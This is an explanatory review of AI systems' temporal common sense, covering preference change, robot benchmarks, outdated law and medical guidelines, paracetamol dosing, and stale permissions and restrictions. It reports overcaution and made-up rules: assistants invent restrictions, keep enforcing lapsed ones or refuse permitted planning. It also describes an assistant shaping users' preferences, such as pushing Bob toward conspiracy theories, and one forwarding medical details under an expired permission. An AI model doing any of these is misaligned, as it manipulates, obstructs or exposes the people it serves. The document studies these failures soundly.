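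Her reason for changing her mind matters. If she will regret the order tomorrow, her request looks like the gym member's change of heart, a temptation that grows as the reward gets closer. If she has been thinking about the change for weeks, it looks more like a considered decision. The assistant could have asked her at the start how she wanted to be able to cancel the rule, and she might have chosen a day's delay. This would deal with many ordinary cases, though on a bad evening she might want to cancel the delay too.

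For the kidney decisions, Keswani and colleagues also ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some combination. They think a change should count if it comes from reflection but not if it comes from tiredness. But choices alone often don't reveal the cause. Some participants considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered most or that they were bored.

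Philosophers have long argued about whether past desires still count. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life. An assistant that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable.

Many desires stop mattering once the person no longer has them. Someone who plans to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. But the poet's ambition never depended on whether he would enjoy the life, so his later dislike doesn't clearly cancel it. However, he is the one who would have to go on living as a poet. Knowing exactly when he held each attitude doesn't settle which one should guide the assistant.

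### Assistants that change what people want

The choice becomes harder when the assistant can influence the preference. In a second version of Alice's story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but satisfied, and she approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

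Carroll and colleagues describe such cases by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which can change from step to step. One natural goal is to judge each step by the preferences the person has at that time:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

In their example, an assistant can turn Bob into a believer by showing him conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, and each later one is worth +100 by his new preferences. The total is 100 after three steps and keeps rising, so an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

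Another option is to judge every step by Bob's original preferences, replacing each θ in the sum with θ₀. This protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he starts out as a believer, the assistant will keep him believing and draw him back in if he begins to have doubts.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals and found a problem with each:

| Goal | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the preferences the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
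| Satisfy the preferences they end up with | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Satisfy the preferences they started with | Can lock them into those preferences |
| Satisfy the preferences they would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Satisfy current preferences without altering how they develop | May leave the assistant almost nothing it can do |
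| Consider only the next step | Favours clickbait and limits what the assistant can achieve |
| Satisfy one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Do only what every version of the person would prefer to having no help | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

The analysis assumes that the assistant already knows all of the person's possible preferences and exactly how they change, so better temporal common sense can't remove the choice between these goals. The mathematics doesn't show which goal to choose either. If Bob were learning to enjoy exercise instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, and many people would welcome the influence.

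The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each goal can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of which wishes count. An assistant might likewise find compromises that people accept.

Influence also weakens the evidence about what someone values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems shape preferences, argues that a test of whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that wins their agreement by shaping what they want. An observer trying to learn what Alice cares about has the same problem. Suppose a record correctly dates every preference she has expressed but omits the assistant's months of reassurance before the last one. The observer can see that she stopped worrying about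 her diet, but can't tell whether that was because of the assistant's influence.

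## Time in robots and other embodied models

A user can ignore a chat assistant's outdated advice, but a robot that makes the same mistake may have thrown away the user's dinner before anyone notices. Robots also have to work while the things around them keep changing. This takes three abilities, which robot tests tend to mix. For someone frying an egg, they are:

- **Knowing how things change with time.** An egg sets within minutes and burns if it stays on the heat.
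- **Seeing how far the change has gone.** The white of this egg is still runny.
- **Acting before it is too late.** The burner has to be off before the egg burns.

We can't tell from a burned egg which ability the robot lacked. The first ability is temporal common sense, but the third also depends on the robot's speed and dexterity.

### What robot models know

Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, and train it further on robot data. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tests how much everyday knowledge such models can still use. A simulated robot arm answers each of 1,720 questions by putting a cube on one of two pictures, so guessing scores 50%.

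The table shows the percentage of correct answers in six of the twelve categories. Magma, which did clearly better than the other models, was trained on ordinary questions about pictures as well as robot data.

| Category | Magma | Other robot models |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 89 | 82–91 |
| State of an object | 59 | 44–53 |
| Time | 77 | 37–52 |
| Living things | 77 | 45–58 |
| Traffic | 80 | 46–57 |
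| Public information | 88 | 46–64 |

Most of these models can tell red from blue but do little better than chance on the state of an object. Object state is hard even when no robot arm is involved. In a simpler test with written answers, ordinary vision-language models scored only 52% to 69% on it, although nearly all of them scored at least 96% on the time category.

The last two rows stand in for social norms, but they cover only a small part of what a household robot would need to know, such as not to throw away a guest's food. Kachaev and colleagues say a robot should understand food safety, but they didn't test it.

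Some of the missing knowledge is still inside the models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from a model's internal activity. For a model called π0, the best classifier was right about 65% of the time when it used activity from the part that processes images and language, but only 55% when it used activity from the part that produces movements. For Magma, the figures were 75% and 73%. Language models have a similar problem when they note that an appointment has passed and then help the user prepare for it.

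### Seeing how far a change has gone

Tests of the second ability mostly use photographs. *TimeCausality* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed models 700 pairs of pictures, such as a banana before and after it became overripe, and asked which came later. It showed each pair in both orders. GPT-4o, now an old model, got both orders right for 43.4% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing separately each time. GPT-4o mini was right 98.6% of the time in one order and 1.4% in the other, so it almost always chose the same position.

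Judging one banana is harder than putting two pictures in order, because the robot also has to decide whether the fruit is still worth eating. Appearance may not be enough to tell. *Deep Learning-Based Meat Freshness Detection with Segmentation and OOD-Aware Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts photographs of fresh and spoiled meat, but the labels for its packaged meat are based on appearance. Meat past its use-by date can look fine and still be dangerous, so a robot would also need to know the date or how long the meat had been there.

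### Acting in time

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboClock*, concentrate on the third ability. Their benchmark has 60 simulated tasks from laboratories, hospitals, kitchens, factories and games, with three kinds of time constraint:

- **A time window (19 tasks).** The robot has to turn off a tap while the water level is within a target band, which it crosses in six seconds at the easy level. Too early is as bad as too late.
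- **A reaction to an event (24 tasks).** A warning appears at an unpredictable moment, and the robot has to press the emergency stop within three seconds.
- **A minimum rate (17 tasks).** The robot has to keep a feeder stocked with balls while a machine takes one every 12 seconds.

Most robot simulators pause while the model thinks. RoboClock can also count that time. It measures how long the model took, moves the scene forward by that much under the robot's previous commands, and only then carries out the new action. Each model therefore gets separate scores for finishing a task at all, finishing it on time if thinking is free, and finishing it on time when thinking counts. These are the percentages at the easy level:

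| Who controls the robot | Finished at all | On time, thinking free | On time, thinking counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 12.8 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| OpenWAM-α, trained on the same 45 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.5 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 1.0 |

Human operators using remote control finished every task and were on time in 96% of attempts. The last three models in the table are general vision-language models with no robot training. They controlled the arm through software tools. π0.5, a small, fast vision-language-action model, did only slightly worse when thinking time counted, but it finished none of the 15 tasks left out of its training.

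These scores measure temporal common sense much less well than they seem to, because a robot can also fail for physical reasons, such as being unable to grip a valve handle. Astra failed 77% of attempts even without time limits. Imposing the limits raised its failure rate by another 4 percentage points, and counting its thinking time raised it by 16. So in most attempts, the robot failed before its judgment of time could decide the outcome.

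A robot can fail at the same task in very different ways. In one chemistry task, it has to close a valve when the liquid in a flask turns pale pink. Opus 5.5 once knocked the valve shut after less than 1 of the required 18 millilitres. In another attempt, it reached for the valve at the right moment but missed. Astra closed the valve properly, but only after the liquid had turned strongly pink.

Much of the loss from thinking time also comes from slow hardware. When Zhao and colleagues simulated faster text generation, from 35 to 3,000 tokens a second, Astra's score with thinking time counted rose from 5.7% to 18.0%, even though its knowledge of how things change stayed the same.

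A smaller experiment gives more evidence about what a robot understands. The researchers trained π0.5 on laboratory tasks, including one in which it leaves an object immersed for 12 seconds, then lifts it out. After training, they changed the instruction.

| Stated immersion time | Correct moment to lift | Actual moment | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds, as in training | 16.0 s | 16.1 s | 6 of 10 |
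| 15 seconds | 19.0 s | 16.1 s | 0 of 10 |
| 9 seconds | 13.1 s | Never lifted it | 0 of 10 |

The robot had learned how long after the start of the episode to lift, not how long to wait. Such a robot would not have connected the words "for longer" to a length of time, so someone who asked it to leave their tea bag in for longer would get the same tea as before, and the robot would seem to have ignored their taste.

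### An egg that was ready and then burned

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) describes how a much more capable system performs when the world keeps moving while it computes. Astra came close to perfect scores on several standard robot benchmarks when it had demonstrations to learn from and up to ten times the usual number of steps, but those simulators pause during its computation. On one benchmark, the usual limit allows between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while the computing took 55 minutes on average.

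A physical robot's surroundings can change while it deliberates. On a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single attempt at handling an object took more than an hour.

The researchers also built a simulated flat in which the clock keeps running. In one episode, Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds. The burner was not off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. Astra knew what to do and could see when to do it, so the first two abilities were adequate here and the third was not.

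A slow robot can make up for some of this by starting early. If it needs 90 seconds to turn off a burner, it should begin when the egg has 90 seconds to go, so it has to predict when the egg will be done rather than wait until it is. Slowness therefore makes temporal common sense more important. The robot also has to know its own speed. The agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests typically misjudged how long their work would take by a factor of at least 2.6, usually by overestimating it. A robot that overestimated by a factor of 2.6 would start 234 seconds ahead and turn off the burner 144 seconds too soon.

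Many existing tests would have passed the charred egg. They check whether a goal holds in a single state of the simulated world, and a standard definition of "cooked" is that the food has at some point exceeded a certain temperature, so a burned egg still counts as cooked. Some tests also stop as soon as the goal holds, so they would have ended with the egg ready and the burner still on. Checking only the final state misses other lapses too. In another episode, Astra put away milk and then carried fruit to the table, leaving the fridge open for nearly eight minutes, but the door was closed by the end.

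The researchers propose judging the whole sequence of events by what it is worth to the person. In their example, someone asks for breakfast and has to leave in 15 minutes. Toast alone earns 0.5, egg and toast 0.8, and egg, toast and coffee 1. Breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes and then loses it steadily, reaching zero at 30. If we multiply the two, egg and toast after 10 minutes is worth 0.8, but the full breakfast after 20 minutes is worth only

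1 × (30 − 20)/15 ≈ 0.67

The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers describe their household episodes as few and qualitative. They don't establish how often Astra burns eggs.

### Evidence that disappears

Sometimes what runs out is the chance to learn something. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models*, put models in a simulated escape room. When the model plays a recorder, a password appears somewhere in the room for 20 seconds and then vanishes for good. Moving, turning and picking things up all use time. If the model finds the password after t seconds, it scores

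1 − t/20

and if it misses the password, it scores zero. An agent built on GPT-4o averaged 68%, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 56% and Gemini 3 Pro 47%. Two other models scored nothing.

One of those two, MGM-Omni, never escaped from the equivalent untimed rooms either, so its zero is weak evidence about how it handles time. The other, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, escaped from 3 of the 11 untimed rooms, as many as the Thinking version did. Trouble with the time limit is therefore a more plausible explanation for its zero, though there were only 11 timed rooms. All five models are now old. The recording also tells the model how to find the password, so the test shows little about whether a model would realise unprompted that evidence won't last.

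A household robot would often have to work out for itself how long evidence stays useful. A warm kettle shows that somebody has just made tea, but it stays warm for perhaps half an hour, and a robot that looks later learns nothing from it about whether they are at home. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of household hazards, also accounts for the time that looking takes. Time passes with every action, so a robot that investigates a leak for too long may let the kitchen flood.

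### Judging whether something is still good

No robot test with published results appears to require the robot to judge whether food, medicine or an instruction is still good. An early system in *Smart Home Appliances* (2019) answered questions about pictures of fridges, including how many items had spoiled, but it didn't control a robot.

The closest robot test is *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), which has ten simulated hospital chores. One involves stocking boxes of gloves in order of expiry, and others involve insulin and chemotherapy doses. So far, models have attempted only three of the other chores.

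In one chore they did attempt, the robot must follow an instruction it can no longer see. A card shown only at the start names the forceps the surgeon wants to keep, and the robot must later take the other pair. In two of the six runs it took the pair the surgeon wanted, so a robot can evidently drop an instruction too soon as well as follow one for too long.

Other tests cover changes that the robot has seen. In one part of *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the robot's history shows an object before and after it moves or changes, and the robot then has to act on the latest state. The best model without a special memory system, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 53.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4 succeeded 46.7%. The memory system TeleMem raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 25.8% to 72.0%, but lowered its score from 19.0% to 4.2% on tasks that required remembering a failed attempt,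 such as finding a drawer locked. A perfect score on moved objects wouldn't show that a robot can recognise food that has spoiled in a closed fridge.

*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) describes the test most relevant to understanding people. In its simulated households, one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. A robot has to find household objects without being told that anyone is ill. The objects turn up in different places during the illness. For instance, a glass is more likely to be on the bedside table than in the kitchen.

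A simple rule that searched the rooms where an object had been seen, starting with the most recent, found the object in the first room it searched 82.1% of the time. Robots that relied on a language model's written summaries did so 76% to 77% of the time. The difference was clearer when the illness returned. The rule's accuracy on objects that had changed rooms fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by only 31 on the first day of the second. With one kind of summary, accuracy fell by 51 points and then 48. The comparison between illnesses covers only three households, so the sizes of these drops are rough.

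The summaries had lost the reason for the change. A week after the first recovery, they contained 426 notes that placed objects where they had been during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone was sick. Most gave a time of day or the word "always". When the researchers told one system about the illness, it correctly predicted where things would go, but in seven of eight runs it later deleted the illness from its notes. A robot with such notes treats a sick person's bedside glass as a habit. It may keep bringing water to the bedroom after the person recovers, and it misses the chance to help when they next fall ill.

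### Clearing out the fridge

Suppose a robot's owner says on Thursday evening, "Clear out the fridge." The robot finds a box of leftover curry, a bottle of eye drops and a cake with a note reading "For tomorrow!" The instruction doesn't mention any of them, so the robot has to work out which ones the owner wants to keep.

Suppose a robot finds an undated box of curry in its owner's fridge. If a photograph the robot took two days ago doesn't show the box, the curry has been there for two days at most, and an owner who hates waste will probably want to eat it. If the box was already there two weeks ago, the same owner will want it gone. The owner dislikes waste in both cases, but that is a reason to keep the curry only while someone can still eat it.

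The label on the eye drops gives an expiry date of next March and an instruction to discard them 28 days after opening, so the robot needs to know when the owner opened the bottle. It also needs to know whether the treatment is over, because someone who still needs the drops would want to replace an expired bottle, not just find it missing. The robot should set the bottle aside and ask the owner.

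Whether the robot should keep the cake depends on when the owner wrote the note. If the owner wrote it today, the cake is for this Friday and must stay. If the owner wrote it last Thursday, the occasion has passed and the cake is probably a leftover too. When the robot can't tell, the earlier rule about checking applies. Even if the chance that the cake is for this Friday is only 5%, the robot should ask if throwing it away by mistake would be more than 20 times as much trouble as asking.

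The instruction is also tied to a particular time. If the owner wanted to make room for a delivery on Friday morning, a robot that does the job on Friday afternoon may throw out the new shopping. If the owner is leaving for a fortnight, the robot should throw out even milk bought today.

As with the spoiled milk, a mistake about the date can mislead the robot about its owner. Suppose it throws away the cake because it wrongly believes the party was last week. If the owner is upset, the robot may conclude they like to hold on to old food, and start leaving mouldy leftovers in the fridge.

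Speed matters even if the robot gets every judgment right. To sort the shelves, it has to take things out and put some of them back. The humanoid in the October study took more than an hour for each attempt to handle an object, and at that pace the food the owner wanted to keep could spoil on the counter.

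## How errors about time distort judgments of harm

A harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as their health, savings, home or privacy. Whether an act causes harm often depends on when it happens. Two painkiller tablets are safe for most adults, but not an hour after the last two. Mowing a lawn bothers few people at noon but can wake the neighbors at midnight. Some harms take days or years to appear, by which time people may blame the wrong thing. An assistant that misjudges timing can therefore approve something dangerous or blame someone who did nothing wrong.

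### Advice that was right once

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German tenant who receives notice to leave in February 2025. He emails the landlord to object, and the landlord replies that an objection needs a handwritten signature. That was the law until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough. A model that learned the old rule will tell the tenant that his objection is invalid, and he may give up a home he could have kept.

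The case is one of 312 test questions that a language model wrote and legal experts checked. The answers to 115 of them depend on a change made after the tested models' training data ended. The table shows the percentage of those 115 questions on which each of two models reached the right outcome.

| Where the model got the law | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40.0 | 24.3 |
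| Web search | 47.0 | 63.5 |
| Statutes in force on the date in the question | 83.5 | 83.5–87.0 |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right by guessing, so even 40% overstates its knowledge. Neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning on any question when answering from memory.

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened, even if it has since changed. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes exceptions, such as new rules that better protect people's rights. In another of Prior and colleagues' cases, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty, which was unlawful until that August. A model that applies today's law will wrongly clear the officer, and will also wrongly blame a landlord who rejected an emailed objection in 2024.

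On 113 questions of this kind, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome 49.6% of the time from memory and 46.9% with web search. Filtering the statutes by date raised accuracy to 72.6%. Web search did better on cases from after October 2014 than on older ones, probably because it tends to find current versions of the law. Every question contained a date, which gave the filter an advantage it would often lack in practice.

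Outdated law is also common in the records that a model might learn from or search. *NitiBench+* (2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. Those decisions may have been correct at the time, but they are an unreliable guide to a dispute today.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a clinical guideline had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. When models were asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Judging whether a doctor acted properly in 2018 requires knowing the 2018 guideline, so this weakness could lead a model to blame doctors for following the best advice they had.

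Giving a model the new guideline solves most of the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but its answer included every part of the change in only 77.9%.

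Models often gave incomplete answers because they left out a detail, such as a condition on who should have the treatment. Most of the incomplete answers don't seem to repeat old advice. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave complete answers only 58.5% of the time, but outdated content remained in just 5.9%. Omissions can still be serious, since two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong.

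### Another dose of paracetamol

Suppose a user writes at 9:00 that they have just taken two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen. Later, they ask whether they can take two more. The NHS's *About paracetamol for adults* sets limits for tablets of this strength: no more than two at once, at least four hours between doses, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. An adult can therefore take n tablets at time t if

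n ≤ 2, t − t_last ≥ 4 hours, and N(t) + n ≤ 8

where t_last is the time of the last dose and N(t) is the number of tablets taken in the previous 24 hours. The answer to the same question changes as follows.

| Time of the question | Earlier doses, two tablets each | Can they take two more? |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 9:00 | No, not until 13:00 |
| 13:30 | 9:00 | Yes |
| 1:30 the next day | 9:00, 13:00, 17:00, 21:00 | No, not until 9:00, because they have already had eight |
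| 9:30 the next day | 9:00, 13:00, 17:00, 21:00 | Yes, because the first dose was more than 24 hours ago |

A model will wrongly approve the dose at 1:30 if it checks only the gap between doses, or if it starts a new count at midnight.

The limits also depend on the person and the product. NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* advises people who weigh less than 50 kg to check their maximum dose with a doctor or pharmacist. In the US, the label on Tylenol Extra Strength requires six hours between doses of 1,000 mg, so someone following it would have to wait until 15:00 instead of 13:00.

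A model without timestamps can't tell 11:00 from 13:30. It should ask when the user took the last dose and how much paracetamol they have had in the past 24 hours, including in cough and cold remedies, which often contain it (NHS Fife, 2025). It should also state the dosing limits so the user can check the answer. Even a model with timestamps should ask about the total, because the user may have taken doses they didn't mention.

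Models rarely ask such questions. *Before You Continue*, whose safety test appeared earlier, includes requests that might break a time rule but come with no information about the time. The 13 models asked for this information in only 3.7% of replies, and the best, Claude Opus 5, did so in 16.7%.

The models also missed most dangers they had enough information to spot. In one scenario, a patient due at 11:30 for a tooth extraction under sedation must stop drinking two hours before arriving. At 10:05, the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, even though the patient should have stopped drinking at 9:30. On average, the models caught 30.5% of such violations in the main test, from 0.1% for GPT-4o mini to 84.9% for Opus 5. In a smaller set of 33 scenarios, stating the elapsed time in the system prompt raised the average from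 33.2% to 62.6%.

For *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit, and labelled each proposed dose as allowed, not allowed or impossible to judge. Eight models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that weren't allowed.

The newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, approved 14.9% of these doses and recognised 78.6% of the questions that lacked vital information. But it approved only 51.4% of the permitted doses. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, only slightly better than the 49.6% a model would get by always answering no. Giving models the product labels improved their accuracy but made some more likely to overlook missing information. Only 44 of the 230 questions were mainly about the gap between doses or the 24-hour total, so these scores also reflect other errors, such as approving too large a single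 dose.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

The danger of taking too much paracetamol is well documented, but Kousar and colleagues document wrong answers rather than injuries. A wrongly approved dose causes harm only if the user takes it because of the approval and takes enough to be hurt.

Suppose a model approves 15% of unsafe doses, that 40% of the users it approves take a dose they would otherwise have skipped, and that one such dose in 500 causes an injury. The expected number of injuries per question about an unsafe dose is

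0.15 × 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.00012

or 12 for every 100,000 questions. Only the 15% comes from the study, and the other figures are invented. A tablet taken half an hour early will rarely hurt anyone, while exceeding the daily limit for a week might.

The same caution applies to the legal and medical tests. The German tenant is fictional, so nobody was evicted, and no patient received the treatments that the two clinicians judged to be wrong. The results show that models make errors that could harm people, but estimating how often such errors cause harm would require following real users.

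### What the clock makes rude

The harm of some acts depends on the time of day rather than on a length of time. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Some of these came from a collection of social rules, including one that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Delphi judged written descriptions, so it could consider the hour only if the description mentioned it. An assistant asked for a smoothie recipe at 5 a.m. has to notice the time itself and consider whether anyone nearby is asleep.

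Models have since become good at predicting how people judge everyday behaviour. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found them more accurate than individual people. They are less good at recognising differences between societies, as *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found when it tested GPT-5 and three later models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

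Cultural differences matter here because people in different countries eat, sleep and expect quiet at different times, although neither result is specifically about time of day. A model could correctly label late-night noise as rude and still be wrong about when night begins. It might then call a family inconsiderate for having dinner in the garden at 22:30 in a town where everyone does the same. A direct test would present the same act and vary only the hour and the place.

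### Harms that come later

Someone who has taken far too much paracetamol can feel well for a day while liver damage develops. They need urgent medical help even without symptoms. An assistant that is told they feel fine may underestimate the danger.

Suppose an overdose has a 20% chance of damaging the liver, and that only 10% of people with damage would notice clear symptoms within a day. If the person feels well after a day, the chance of damage is still

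(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

If 95% of people with damage would have symptoms by the fourth day, feeling well then would lower the chance of damage to about 1%. But treatment works best when it starts early, so the person can't safely wait for that evidence. These figures are again invented, but they illustrate that having no symptoms means little until symptoms would normally have appeared.

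A delay can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Someone who falls ill on Saturday evening may suspect the friend who cooked lunch that day. Campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, usually takes two to five days to cause symptoms, so a meal on Wednesday could be the source. An assistant that considers only the last thing the person ate may support an unfair accusation, and the person may keep eating food from the kitchen that made them ill.

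Relying on old, reassuring information can be dangerous when harm takes years to appear. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how memory can make assistants less safe, lists the risk that an assistant recalls a past negative test result and uses it to justify skipping a recommended screening. The record of the old result is still accurate, but it can't rule out a disease that developed afterwards. The person may feel no effect from the missed screening for years, and during that time the assistant would see no sign of its mistake.

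### Permission that has outlived its reason

A user going into hospital asks an assistant to send medical updates to their sister until they are home. Three months later, the user tells the assistant about an unrelated test result, and the assistant forwards it to her. The user never withdrew the permission, but the reason for it ended when they left hospital.

The assistant has mistaken the user's past agreement for a current wish. If it also takes the user's silence as approval, it may conclude that the user doesn't mind it sharing their medical information, when the user may not know it is still doing so.

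Software often does nothing to stop assistants from relying on outdated permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that keep memories between tasks, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them when circumstances change or to let them expire. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and showed on three systems that old approvals could remain usable after the circumstances that justified them had changed. This shows that the weakness exists in real systems, but doesn't show whether it has harmed anyone.

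An expiry date would help in cases like the hospital stay, though perhaps nobody will know the date in advance. The assistant could record the reason along with the permission and, once the user is home, ask whether the permission still applies. Under the earlier rule for when to check, asking is clearly worthwhile, because a question takes a few seconds and telling the user's sister about a diagnosis can't be undone.

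### Remembering what could hurt someone

Some dangers last much longer than a hospital stay. If a user mentions a severe allergy once, an assistant may need to remember it for years.

In an early test of this, *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) had a user mention a serious allergy, phobia, trauma or physical limitation. After three trivia questions, the user asked about an activity that would be dangerous for them. Ten models took the danger into account 75.1% of the time on average. When the user also mentioned three other people who would love the activity, this fell to 43.2%. In one version of the test, asking the model to consider the user's personal risks and constraints raised the average for six models to 94.6%, compared with 51.5% for a general request to be helpful and harmless.

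Those conversations were only a few messages long. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) placed a personal fact in the middle of a long history and later asked a question that depended on the fact but didn't mention it. For example, a user with a nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. Six memory systems could recall such facts when asked directly, in some cases every time, but none applied them in more than 14.4% of the indirect requests. Keeping a user profile always in view raised the score to 68.8%. When the same model could see the fact itself, it gave suitable answers 84.0% of the time.

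Forgetting an allergy is less dangerous if the assistant realises that it needs to ask. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model's working memory to a fifth of its size, as a phone might. The model then recalled safety facts the user had mentioned in passing at most 1% of the time, compared with 97% with full memory. But in 99% of failures, it asked the user to repeat the information instead of inventing it. The final question asked for the fact directly, though, so the need for it was obvious. With the macaron recipe, a model that has forgotten the allergy has no such cue to ask.

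A permanent profile should also record how long each danger is likely to last. *MemEvoBench* includes cases in which an assistant repeats old health advice even though pregnancy, ageing or a new illness has changed what is safe. Someone who has always taken ibuprofen for migraines may need different advice once she is pregnant. After the birth, an assistant that still has "pregnant" in her profile will keep warning her about a danger that has passed.

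### Dangers that have passed

An assistant that keeps enforcing a restriction that has ended also sets back the person's interests. It might refuse to plan a training programme for someone whose doctor told them a year ago to avoid heavy lifting for six weeks. But a date in the past doesn't always mean a restriction has ended. NHS Fife's paracetamol leaflet was due for review in March 2026, but its advice applies until a new version replaces it.

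Models can usually follow a change when it appears in the current conversation. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), users set a rule and then withdrew or changed it. Seven models kept enforcing the old rule in only 1 of 35 tests. When the prompt also included an outdated list of active rules, they did so in 26 of 35 tests, and with a corrected list, in none. Keeping a profile permanently in the prompt can help an assistant remember an allergy, but if nobody updates the profile, it can also lead the assistant to enforce restrictions that no longer apply.

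Small models can struggle even without an outdated list. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that a model with 8 billion parameters resumed following withdrawn instructions in programming tasks, especially when it had to track many instructions. A one-sentence note saying that an instruction no longer applied helped noticeably.

An assistant might not check a restriction that looks settled. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave six models six notes about a business decision, including one that ruled out a tempting option. A newer record had withdrawn that restriction, but the models could check the sources of only two notes. They followed the outdated restriction in 77.3% of trials, mostly because they had checked other notes. When the experimenter used one of the two checks on the restriction's source, the models followed the newer record in 145 of 150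 trials. In a later experiment, telling the models to prioritise checking notes that limited a possible course of action worked just as well.

Assistants also invent restrictions and then preserve them. In *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six systems managed simulated people's affairs for 60 days. The researchers classified 1,936 failures and attributed 18.9% mainly to restrictions that the task didn't impose. In one case, a rent-review request failed on day 19, and Qwen guessed that it needed another record before trying again. It saved the guess as an instruction and was still waiting for the record on day 24, although no rule required it.

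In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding it to contact someone. It made a permitted enquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the false note and in all 60 with a corrected one. Even with the corrected note, it made no contact when a real rule forbade it.

A danger that has passed can also mislead an assistant about what someone fears. Suppose a user asks for a walking route that avoids an aggressive dog. The dog's owner moves away with it a month later, but the assistant keeps suggesting the detour and the user keeps following it without much thought. If the assistant assumes that the user is choosing freely and knows the dog has gone, it will treat each walk as evidence of a general fear of dogs. If it thinks someone with that fear is three times as likely to take the detour as someone without it, five walks will raise the odds of the fear from even to 243 to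 1.

The walks are weak evidence, because most people follow the route they are given. The assistant's suggestions also give the user no chance to show that they would happily walk past other dogs. The assistant could find out by offering the direct route again or asking whether the dog is still there.
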